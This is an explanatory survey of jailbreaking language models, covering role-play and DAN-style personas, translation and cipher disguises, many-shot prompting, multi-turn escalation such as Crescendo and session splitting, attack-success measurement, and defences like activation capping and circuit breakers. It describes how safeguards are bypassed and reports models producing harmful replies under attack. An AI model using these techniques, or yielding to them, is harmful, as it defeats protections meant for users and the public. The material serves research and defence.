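# Jailbreaking language models through conversation: effects that end with the session and permanent changes to the weights

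## What a jailbreak is, and the two places where a model's behaviour can be changed

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something that its safety training or its provider's rules forbid. The term comes from mobile phones, where jailbreaking means altering the phone's software to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. It is slightly misleading for language models, because most jailbreaks change only the text that the model reads, and the next conversation starts with the same model as before. Someone with the right access can also permanently change the model's weights.

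### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the function returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software runs the function once per token, each time drawing a token according to those probabilities and adding it to the end of the sequence.

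A model's context is all the input it processes before it produces the next token. In a chat product, the context contains the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages the product has fetched. A session is one conversation with its own context. A chat model seems to remember earlier messages only because software feeds the whole conversation back in at every turn.

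All this material arrives as a single stream. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, which means that text that should only be data can act as an instruction.

Developers train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of internet text, where it picks up most of its knowledge, including some that the developer would rather it did not share. Developers then train it in smaller rounds on good answers and on human preferences between answers. These later rounds include refusal training, which adjusts the weights so that, after a harmful request, the tokens of a refusal become much more likely than the tokens of an answer. Most of what the model learned earlier remains, so attackers can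 try to recover it.

A filter is a classifier, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that inspects the user's message, the reply or the whole conversation and can block it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes filters that the company deliberately set to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

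In a product with all these layers, a harmful request succeeds only if it passes an input filter, the model answers it despite its refusal training, and the answer passes an output filter. Many products have fewer layers.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, who writes to the model directly to get around restrictions on its output. Anthropic uses the word for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, whether by evading a filter or by overcoming refusal training. Neither definition specifies the restrictions themselves; the provider sets them, and people disagree about where the limits are.

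A dispute in June 2026 concerned what counts as a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. The company considered the technique minor because it produced only routine defensive work that much weaker models could also do. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the report, went further and called the behaviour "the model working as intended", in remarks that Willison reproduced on his weblog. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary coding by mistake.

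Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks behaviour that filters block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of that model, but that someone probably would.

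Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though people often use the two names interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user works against the provider's rules, whereas prompt injection here usually means that a third party plants text in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to mislead the model into acting against its own user. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of praise in a CV for an automated screener to pick up, which is an attempt at prompt injection even though nobody has asked the model for anything forbidden.

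Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected in March 2024 to confusing it with jailbreaking. Prompt injection, he argued, requires an application that combines trusted instructions with untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety measures (Willison, 2024). The security company Pillar Security points out that two widely used catalogues of threats, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, still classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. That classification has some logic, because both attacks exploit the single stream of text. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work Willison summarised in June 2026, found that models rely more on the style of a passage than on the labels that mark who wrote it. Rewording attack text to remove the telltale style reduced average attack success from 61% to 10%.

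### Query, history and weights

A little notation makes the two places visible. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks that run over several turns, treat the model's reply as a random draw that depends on the current query and the history. They leave the weights out of the general formula to keep the notation uniform, and their survey does not cover attacks that modify the model. With the weights put back in, the reply at turn *t* is a draw from

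**V(reply | query, history; weights)**

Here V is the model under attack, and the expression stands for the probabilities it assigns to all possible replies. The query is the user's latest message. The history is everything else in the context. It starts as the system prompt and grows after each turn to include the query and the reply. The model's earlier answers therefore help shape its next one, but its weights do not change however long the conversation runs.

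A conversational jailbreak changes the query, the history or both, but not the weights. Its effect normally ends with the session, because a new session starts with a new history. Weight modification, by further training or direct editing, affects every later conversation with that copy of the model. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, make the same distinction between attacks at the inference stage, which rely on crafted inputs, and attacks at the training stage, which need altered training data or weights.

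The formula leaves out filters and sampling settings. V represents only the model, so a reply can be likely under V and still be blocked by a filter before it reaches the user. Sampling settings control how random each draw is. They can affect whether a model refuses, but they apply to one request at a time and don't change the weights, so their effects are temporary.

In practice, the two routes differ in the access they require. A conversational jailbreak requires only the ability to send messages, which NIST calls query access and an ordinary chat account provides. The programming interfaces that companies sell to developers accept some forms of input that a chat window does not, so a jailbreak that works through one may be impossible through the other.

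Changing the weights requires what NIST calls model control. Some providers offer a limited form of it through a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains the model further on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered copy without holding the weights. The provider can inspect the examples and keep its filters running. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights without going through a provider, and whoever runs the copy decides whether it has filters.

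### From hand-written prompts to automated conversations

Prompt injection became publicly known shortly before jailbreaking did. On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that plain English could make OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon a translation task and print text the attacker chose. Willison named the attack "prompt injection" the next day, according to the history of jailbreaking on the website Failure First.

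OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and users soon began writing jailbreaks by hand. Through the winter and into 2023, they traded prompts that told the model to play a character without rules. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Writing these prompts took patience and some feel for the model, but no technical skill.

In July 2023 a research team showed that a program could generate an effectively unlimited supply of attack strings that worked on both open and closed models (Willison, 2023). Willison tried one on ChatGPT, and it worked. Other researchers soon used a second language model to write the attacks. In the set-up NIST describes, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. The score then guides the next attempt without human intervention.

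Those systems mostly looked for one message that would work. Crescendo, an attack published in 2024, spread the attempt over a conversation in which each message looked harmless. Its inventors first ran it by hand, then automated it with another model. By 2026, testing over several turns was routine, and Li and colleagues had surveyed attacks that split a single aim across separate sessions. That summer, Cisco's researchers tried multi-turn attacks on the major chatbots. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that no model fully resisted the attacks and that the highest success rate was 88%.

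### What an attack success rate measures

Papers in this field commonly report figures like that 88%. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when the testers asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under a jailbreak.

The attack success rate is the share of forbidden test requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the judge scores each request 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the rate is the sum of the scores divided by the number of requests. The judge only measures compliance and, unlike a filter, does not block anything.

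With thousands of replies to grade, the judge is almost always a program, either a classifier built for the purpose or a general chat model given grading instructions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared both kinds with human verdicts on 596 replies. The purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the replies that people had called harmful, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was a false alarm. Three small chat models raised few false alarms but caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies.

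The choice of judge greatly changes the reported success rate. Gao's figures imply that people judged about 45% of the replies harmful. For the same replies, the classifier would have reported a success rate of about 53%, and the three chat models about 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the grading instructions or test a frontier model as a judge, so the worst of these numbers may not reflect current practice. Still, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which also used fairly small models, similarly concluded that the reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

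A judge can also distort a comparison when it is equally accurate on both sides. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

**reported rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))**

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. In their example, two models each actually comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Its errors are mostly missed successes on the first model and mostly false alarms on the second, so the measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first model is safer.

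The number of tries matters at least as much. Some studies count a request as a success if any one of many attempts gets through. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and a reported success rate of 89%, while its rival had one try and a rate of 31%. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, without a jailbreak. They drew 50 replies to each plain request with the randomness turned up, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though that study used a different judge.

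Li and colleagues count a multi-turn jailbreak as successful if the judge's score reaches a fixed threshold at any turn within the turn limit. A ten-turn test therefore gives the attacker up to ten scored chances at each request, so its success rate is not directly comparable to that of a single-message attack, which gets only one.

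## Techniques that change how a request looks: role-play, disguise and examples in the prompt

The oldest conversational jailbreaks change how a forbidden request is presented but keep its aim. The user sets the request inside a story, writes it in another language or a code, or places it after a long run of examples in which an assistant complies. These techniques alter the query or the conversation history without changing the model's weights. They work when refusal training has taught the model to refuse based more on how harmful requests usually look than on their content.

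### Two explanations from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and researchers still use both.

Some jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict ordinary text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a user can write a prompt that sets them against each other. For example, the prompt might include a harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply with words that sound like agreement. The model follows it because training discourages refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then unlikely to come next, because ordinary text rarely reverses itself so abruptly. To check that the content of the opening mattered, Wei and colleagues also tried a neutral greeting. On GPT-4, the method worked for 22% of harmful requests with the agreeing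 opening and 6% with the greeting.

The second is mismatched generalisation. Refusal training uses a much narrower range of text than the training before it, so the model can understand some kinds of requests that it has never learned to refuse. The researchers' clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of harmful requests in this form, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it lacked the ability to understand them.

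To test the two ideas, the team ran 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 requests based on the developers' own safety tests, and graded the replies by hand. When the requests were made plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. The best single combination of methods raised compliance to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model, but an attacker might have to try all 28 to find it. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked on it.

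Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem on their own. The training method behind GPT-4's predecessors penalises the model for moving too far from the original text predictor, which builds in a trade-off with safety. Each new ability also gives refusal training more to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their evidence was indirect because they could not inspect how either company had trained its model. They showed instead that attacks designed from the two ideas worked and that altered versions mostly did not.

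*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by these two failure modes. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety tuning on some kinds of input failed to protect most other kinds, which supports the second failure mode. Many real attacks use both weaknesses at once, and *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes jailbreaking as a problem with several mechanisms.

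The success rates have changed a great deal. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the reply was harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
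| Fixed disguises and stock role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive reframing, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that uses the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The top row covers codes, split-up requests, a DAN-style character and similar ready-made wrappers, with nearly 47,000 attempts against each of the two models. The other two rows use an attacker model to write a new version for each request. *aiXamine* (2026) shows the same divide between ready-made and rewritten prompts across companies. On a set of known attacks called "Jailbroken", Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 all scored at least 95 out of 100 for robustness. Against PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, Gemini 3 scored 20, Grok 4.1 scored 38, GPT-5 scored 75 and Claude 4.5 scored 96.

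So developers have largely fixed the specific weaknesses that people exploited in 2023. This doesn't refute the argument about scale, because they trained their models against published attacks as well as making them bigger. Attackers can still succeed, mostly by finding a version of an attack that the training did not cover.

### Role-play and professional framing

A role-play jailbreak gives the model a character, or the request a setting, that makes answering seem appropriate. The setting may be openly fictional, as with DAN, or a plausible job such as research or security testing. The method exploits competing objectives. Staying in character follows the user's instructions and fits the pattern of ordinary text, where characters tend to keep speaking as they began.

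Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a model's character in its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Each layer's list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The team had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each play 275 roles. Each role had five system prompts, with 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed replies that did not express the role, and the team averaged the activations over the rest to get one point per role.

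Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these points, and the most important direction was almost the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary replies, with no role assigned, lay close to the consultant end. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for ordinary replies minus the average for role-playing ones. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default persona.

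The axis seems to predate refusal training. The main directions were nearly identical in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, and pushing such models along the axis made them describe themselves more like helpful professionals. On this reading, later training moves the model to one region of an existing space of characters, and the researchers argue that this training holds the model there only loosely.

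Role-play jailbreaks exploit how loosely models are tied to their Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues paired harmful questions with instructions to adopt a persona likely to answer them, making 1,100 combinations. The three models they tested gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Shifting the models' activations towards the Assistant persona during the reply significantly reduced the share of harmful replies. The models mostly still answered, but with harmless advice.

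Other studies suggest that the character is only part of the mechanism. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models deliberately trained to have an evil persona. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the internal direction for that persona, while failed direct requests barely activated it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) separated the character from the surrounding scenario in four open-weight models. With no character assigned, cancelling the scenario's internal effect cut harmful compliance by between 13 and 72 percentage points. With a character present, the same kind of edit still cut compliance by 68 points in Gemma but had almost no effect in several Qwen tests. A scenario can therefore cause much of the harmful compliance without a persona, at least in some models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) offers one possible reason.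 It found signs that models use partly the same machinery to separate the assistant from a role-played character as they do to separate it from a story.

#### Conversations that cause persona drift

A model can also leave its default persona when nobody is attempting a jailbreak, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The target models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but all three moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI.

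Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing and how-to questions kept the model in its default persona. It drifted when users pressed it to reflect on its own nature, demanded that it describe its experiences, asked for a particular authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress. The latest message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before. Earlier conversation still affected the model indirectly, because it influenced what the user wrote.

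Drift makes harmful replies more likely without guaranteeing them. The team asked harmful questions after 2,750 role-playing first turns. Replies to these questions tended to be harmful more often when the first turn was farther from the Assistant end, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered: an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered unethical questions. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back towards its default persona, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

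#### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues turned the axis into a defence. Activation capping sets a floor on how far a reply may move from the Assistant end. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activation *h* with

**h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)**

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to length one, *h·v* is the activation's position along it, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds two units along the axis, raising the position to 5. The parts of the activation unrelated to the axis don't change.

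The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, roughly where the average ordinary reply lies. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly.

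That is a large effect with no measured downside, but the jailbreaks had worked so often that a 60% cut would still leave between a quarter and a third of them producing harmful replies. The team also chose the best of many settings using the same tests it reported, so capping might work less well on new attacks. None of the models tested was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning. Capping needs access to the activations, so only whoever runs the model can apply it. It leaves the stored weights unchanged and has to run during every reply.

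Two later studies limit how far these findings extend. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real work with coding agents to question the stability of coding conversations. They gave 23 models the context from one session of 1,242 turns and asked the models about themselves. In 17 of the models, answers were at least 0.3 points less assistant-like on a three-point scale than answers after meaningless filler of the same length. The shift appeared at the earliest point measured and did not build up steadily. It was mainly a change of manner, such as naming a favourite programming language where the model would normally deny having preferences. *ContextEcho* did not test whether the models had become easier to jailbreak.

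#### Role-play on current models

Stock characters now rarely work on the strongest models, but a framing written for the specific request still can. In Franco's tests, one persuasive reframing succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1, almost as often as a full automated search. Compared with Fable 5, the success rate rose most steeply for requests about crime and economic abuse, from 0.5% to 15.7%. In about a fifth of the confirmed cases, the model began with a refusal or a caution and then supplied the harmful content.

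Part of the difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. He considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain. All the rates are probably too low for the bare models, because the judges saw only replies that a faster first check had flagged. However, the tests did not simulate the extra filters and monitoring of a finished product.

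There is less evidence on other models. *ADVERSA* (2026) held five conversations with each of three models. An academic framing jailbroke both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the first message, and a claim of professional testing also worked on Opus. Five conversations per model are far too few to estimate a success rate. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests written by human testers and refuses fewer harmless ones.

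Training a model to resist professional framing is probably harder than training it to resist a stock character, because honest users write the same way. Novelists, fraud investigators and security testers have real reasons to ask about harmful things, and the model usually can't check who is asking. A developer who trains it to refuse all such requests would also turn those people away.

### Disguise by language, code or indirect wording

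A disguise changes how a request looks without changing its meaning. The model can still understand the request, but its refusal training has little or no effect, which is the simplest form of mismatched generalisation.

Translation was one of the simplest early disguises. Refusal training relied heavily on English, but models could also answer in many other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a 79% success rate on GPT-4 for requests in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The rate was below 15% for widely used languages.

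In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested 18 languages in four tiers, from the best-resourced to the least, and found that safety dropped sharply between the second and third tiers in every model they tried. Earlier interpretability research had found that refusals depend on particular directions in a model's activations. They found that harmful requests in low-resource languages produced activations too weak along those directions to trigger a refusal, although the refusal mechanism was still intact. Mixing languages within a request, another disguise they tested, remained effective down to the lowest tier.

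Translation does not always help an attacker. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested general frontier models and models built for Korean on English and Korean versions of 1,235 tasks about threats to security and public safety. The Korean versions generally drew less harmful content, which surprised the researchers.

Some of that apparent safety came from the attacks rather than the models. Most of the prompts used jailbreak tactics devised in English, which may be less effective in translation. When the team removed the tactics and asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open-weight models were less safe. This helps reconcile the study with the review, which still finds widespread weakness in low-resource languages. Korean also has far more text online than the languages that did worst in earlier tests, so the experiment provides little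 evidence about those languages.

Codes have lost most of their effectiveness against the leading models, as the top row of Franco's table suggests. In *aiXamine*'s tests of requests written in ciphers, GPT-4o scored 65 out of 100 for robustness and GPT-5 scored 97, while Claude rose from 72 in version 3.5 to almost 100 in version 4.5. Encoded text is easy to recognise, and developers can generate as many encoded training examples as they like. Combinations of techniques are harder to prepare for. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), defences that hold against individual techniques can fail when an attacker combines them.

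Indirect wording is less conspicuous than a code because it looks like ordinary prose. The user replaces the revealing words or describes the thing without naming it. Cisco, which sells security products, found that single-message attacks succeeded only 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Across the models it tested, the single-message attacks that still worked mostly used a few methods, including mild paraphrase.

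Disguising a request used to make the jailbroken answer worse in many cases, because decoding the request and keeping up a strange format takes some of the model's capacity. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, whereas the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks than on factual recall. Disguises now succeed less often on the strongest models, but when one does succeed, the attacker gets a more capable answer. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

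### Many examples in the context

Language models can learn a task from examples in the context without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given several English words with their French translations, for example, a model will translate the next word. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this to get around refusal training. The attacker fills the context with invented exchanges, called "shots", in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end.

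Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied the method in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* in 2024, when developers had just expanded context windows, the amount of text a model can read at once, from the length of an essay to that of several novels. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. In a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The examples did not need to match the subject of the final question, as long as they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone did not get the model to answer questions about deception, but a mixture of other subjects worked as well as examples about deception.

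The basic attack needed a programming interface. Ordinary chat products did not let users insert an invented history.

#### The power law

The effect of additional examples followed a regular curve. Anil and colleagues measured how improbable a harmful reply was, using the negative logarithm of its probability: the lower this number, the more likely the reply. For *n* examples its average was

**C × n^(−α) + K**

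C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the resistance falls as examples accumulate, and K is a floor that it approaches but does not cross. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

**log(resistance) = log C − α × log n**

The intercept, log C, reflects the model's resistance when there are few examples, and the slope, −α, reflects how quickly it learns from them. Harmless tasks such as quizzes followed curves of the same form, which suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from context. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster and so needed fewer examples.

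The researchers found that more safety training raised this line's intercept but left its slope almost unchanged. This was true of both supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones. It was also true of training aimed specifically at the attack, which used harmless replies to prompts containing up to ten examples. The attacker needed a longer prompt, but each additional example still helped.

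According to the formula, when K is zero, an attacker needs (C/L)^(1/α) examples to reach a given level of resistance *L*. If training doubles C, the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many, which is four times as many when α is one half and 32 times as many when α is one fifth. A higher intercept can therefore protect a model when its context window is limited. It gives less protection if the attacker can lower the intercept again, and Anil and colleagues found that adding a competing-objectives attack made harmful replies more likely at every length they tested.

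Changing the prompt worked better in one small test. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Adding demonstrations of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced this to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. The researchers did not check how the warnings affected ordinary use.

#### Later defences

Training can change the slope, at least in a small model. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained the attack followed by an appropriate reply, and others were ordinary exchanges. The researchers assumed that the provider would strip the special markers that separate user and assistant messages, so the attacker would have to imitate them. Fine-tuning greatly flattened the slope and removed it on several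 test sets. The model could still learn harmless patterns from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

This result may differ from the earlier one partly because the two studies trained on prompts with different numbers of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 65 examples and tested with at most 48. Anil and colleagues trained on ten or fewer and tested with up to 30, so their model had to generalise to longer prompts. The small Llama's context window also ruled out a test with hundreds of examples. For one set of harmful questions, its slope was still downward after fine-tuning, and the researchers projected that the attack would start to work at around 256 examples, in a prompt about four times the length of the context window.

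*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that needs less compute and no training. The provider adds one example of a refusal at the end of the prompt, after all of the attacker's examples. This example has a fixed length, so the extra compute does not grow with the length of the attack.

It is less clear how well many-shot jailbreaking works on the newest models. One of Franco's fixed attacks used a few examples and hardly ever succeeded, but a few examples had also failed on Claude 2.0. A fair test would need hundreds of examples, and prompts can now hold more of them, since some models in the 2026 defence study accept up to a million tokens.

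## Techniques that spread a request over several turns

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker sends a message, reads the reply and chooses the next message accordingly. No single message has to contain the whole forbidden request. The model itself writes much of the history, whereas an attacker who fills the context with invented exchanges has to write both sides of them.

Li and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 45 methods that spread a request over several turns. They sorted the methods into four categories by how the attacker organises the harmful aim across the interaction, not by the wording of the messages. A method can belong to more than one category. Two reviewers classified the methods independently, agreed on 40, and settled the other five by discussion.

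### Four ways to organise an attack

Escalation within a dialogue, as in Crescendo, starts with harmless or loosely related messages and moves towards the forbidden request. The early turns make the later request look like a natural next step, and a model tends to continue a conversation the way it has been going. Li and colleagues also include methods that break the request into innocent-looking questions within one conversation. In the notation introduced earlier, escalation works mainly through the history.

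In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same goal but changes the approach. Typically the attacker reads a refusal, works out what triggered it and tries another approach. The attacker may be a person, a program that scores each reply and searches for a higher score, or a language model that plans in ordinary prose. A few of these methods follow a fixed plan, so they take little compute but cannot adapt if the model refuses.

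In branching, an attacker runs several related conversations towards the same goal and uses the results of one to decide which others to extend or abandon. Sending many unrelated prompts is not branching, because the results of one attempt do not inform the next.

In session splitting, an attacker divides the goal into parts, asks for each part in a separate session and joins the answers outside the model, so no session contains the whole goal. This stretches the definition of a jailbreak, since the provider's rules may allow each reply and forbid only the combination. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that criminals already do this, based on attackers' prompt logs that the security group Talos had read.

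The categories differ in observation scope, which is how much a filter must see at once to recognise the attack: one turn, one session or several linked sessions. Li and colleagues could run controlled experiments only on escalation and refinement, because they found no implementations of branching or session splitting that they could take apart in the same way. They based their conclusions about those two categories on analysis of the published designs.

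### Accumulated context against organised intent

A multi-turn attack gives the model a longer context than a single message does, and the attacker arranges that context for a purpose. Published attacks usually change both the length and the arrangement, so there are two possible explanations for why they work. The accumulation hypothesis is that a long history weakens refusals whatever it contains. The organisation hypothesis is that the arrangement matters even when the length stays the same.

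Li and colleagues tested these explanations by putting the same harmful requests to four models in three ways. In the direct condition, they asked outright. In the repetition condition, they asked again after each refusal, with slight rewording, up to a fixed number of times. In the escalation condition, they began with safe, related subjects and approached the request gradually. The repetition and escalation conversations were similar in length.

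| Approach | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Plain repetition | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition added two to six percentage points, and escalation added 39 or more. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The comparison between rows is more informative, and it is strong evidence that extra turns alone are not enough.

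However, repeating the request is not a neutral control. Earlier refusals may make the model more likely to refuse again, because it continues text in keeping with what came before, whereas an escalating conversation contains several helpful answers. Refusals also tend to be short, so two conversations with the same number of turns may differ a lot in length. A better control would have been a long, friendly conversation about an unrelated topic, followed by the same request.

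A second experiment, which used seven models and another attack method, comes closer to this by keeping the number of turns constant and varying only the auxiliary questions before the target request. A deliberately ordered sequence did better than every alternative on four models and tied with one of them on the other three, where it succeeded almost every time. Order seems to matter most on models that are harder to jailbreak.

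The paper cautiously concludes that its results are "consistent with a contribution from intent organization beyond accumulated context volume." That seems right, and the many-shot results also fit, because those prompts were made longer by adding examples of compliance.

### What changes inside the model

Success rates show that escalation works, but not how it affects the model. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined activations during Crescendo attacks, a technique two of them had helped invent. They used the ordinary chat version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and a version with extra training using "circuit breakers", a defence that changes the activations on harmful material so that the model cannot continue producing it.

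Circuit breakers work well against single messages. Their developers reported that single-message attacks not covered in training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The same defended model failed 54.2% of the time against automated Crescendo attacks on ten forbidden objectives. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each Crescendo attempt could run to ten turns and also back up and retry ten times. Even so, a defence that generalised to conversations should have done much better.

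To find out why it had not, the team trained a classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using only the model's activations. They trained it on 2,400 single exchanges of each kind, and it classified unseen single exchanges with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand, because they had found that the automated judge's ratings of success did not always match their own.

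The researchers took the final, harmful reply from each conversation and fed it back to the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The reply's wording stayed the same, so any difference in its activations had to come from the context. The classifier usually marked a much larger share of the reply as harmful when the model received only the last exchange than when it received the full conversation. In most cases, restoring one earlier exchange sharply reduced that share. With the full conversation, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to those for harmless replies. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the objective, the activations moved back towards the harmful group.

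Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these techniques work because no message in the conversation is openly harmful. On this account, the model's internal state stays in the region it occupies for benign requests, so it does not refuse. This is still true at the last turn, when the context holds everything the model needs to produce the forbidden answer.

Another test put the entire conversation into one user message, without the markers that show which parts the assistant wrote. The activations were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. Whether the model had written the earlier answers itself apparently made no particular difference. On this evidence, the division into turns has little effect of its own, but an attacker needs the turns to get the model to write the text that the later request relies on.

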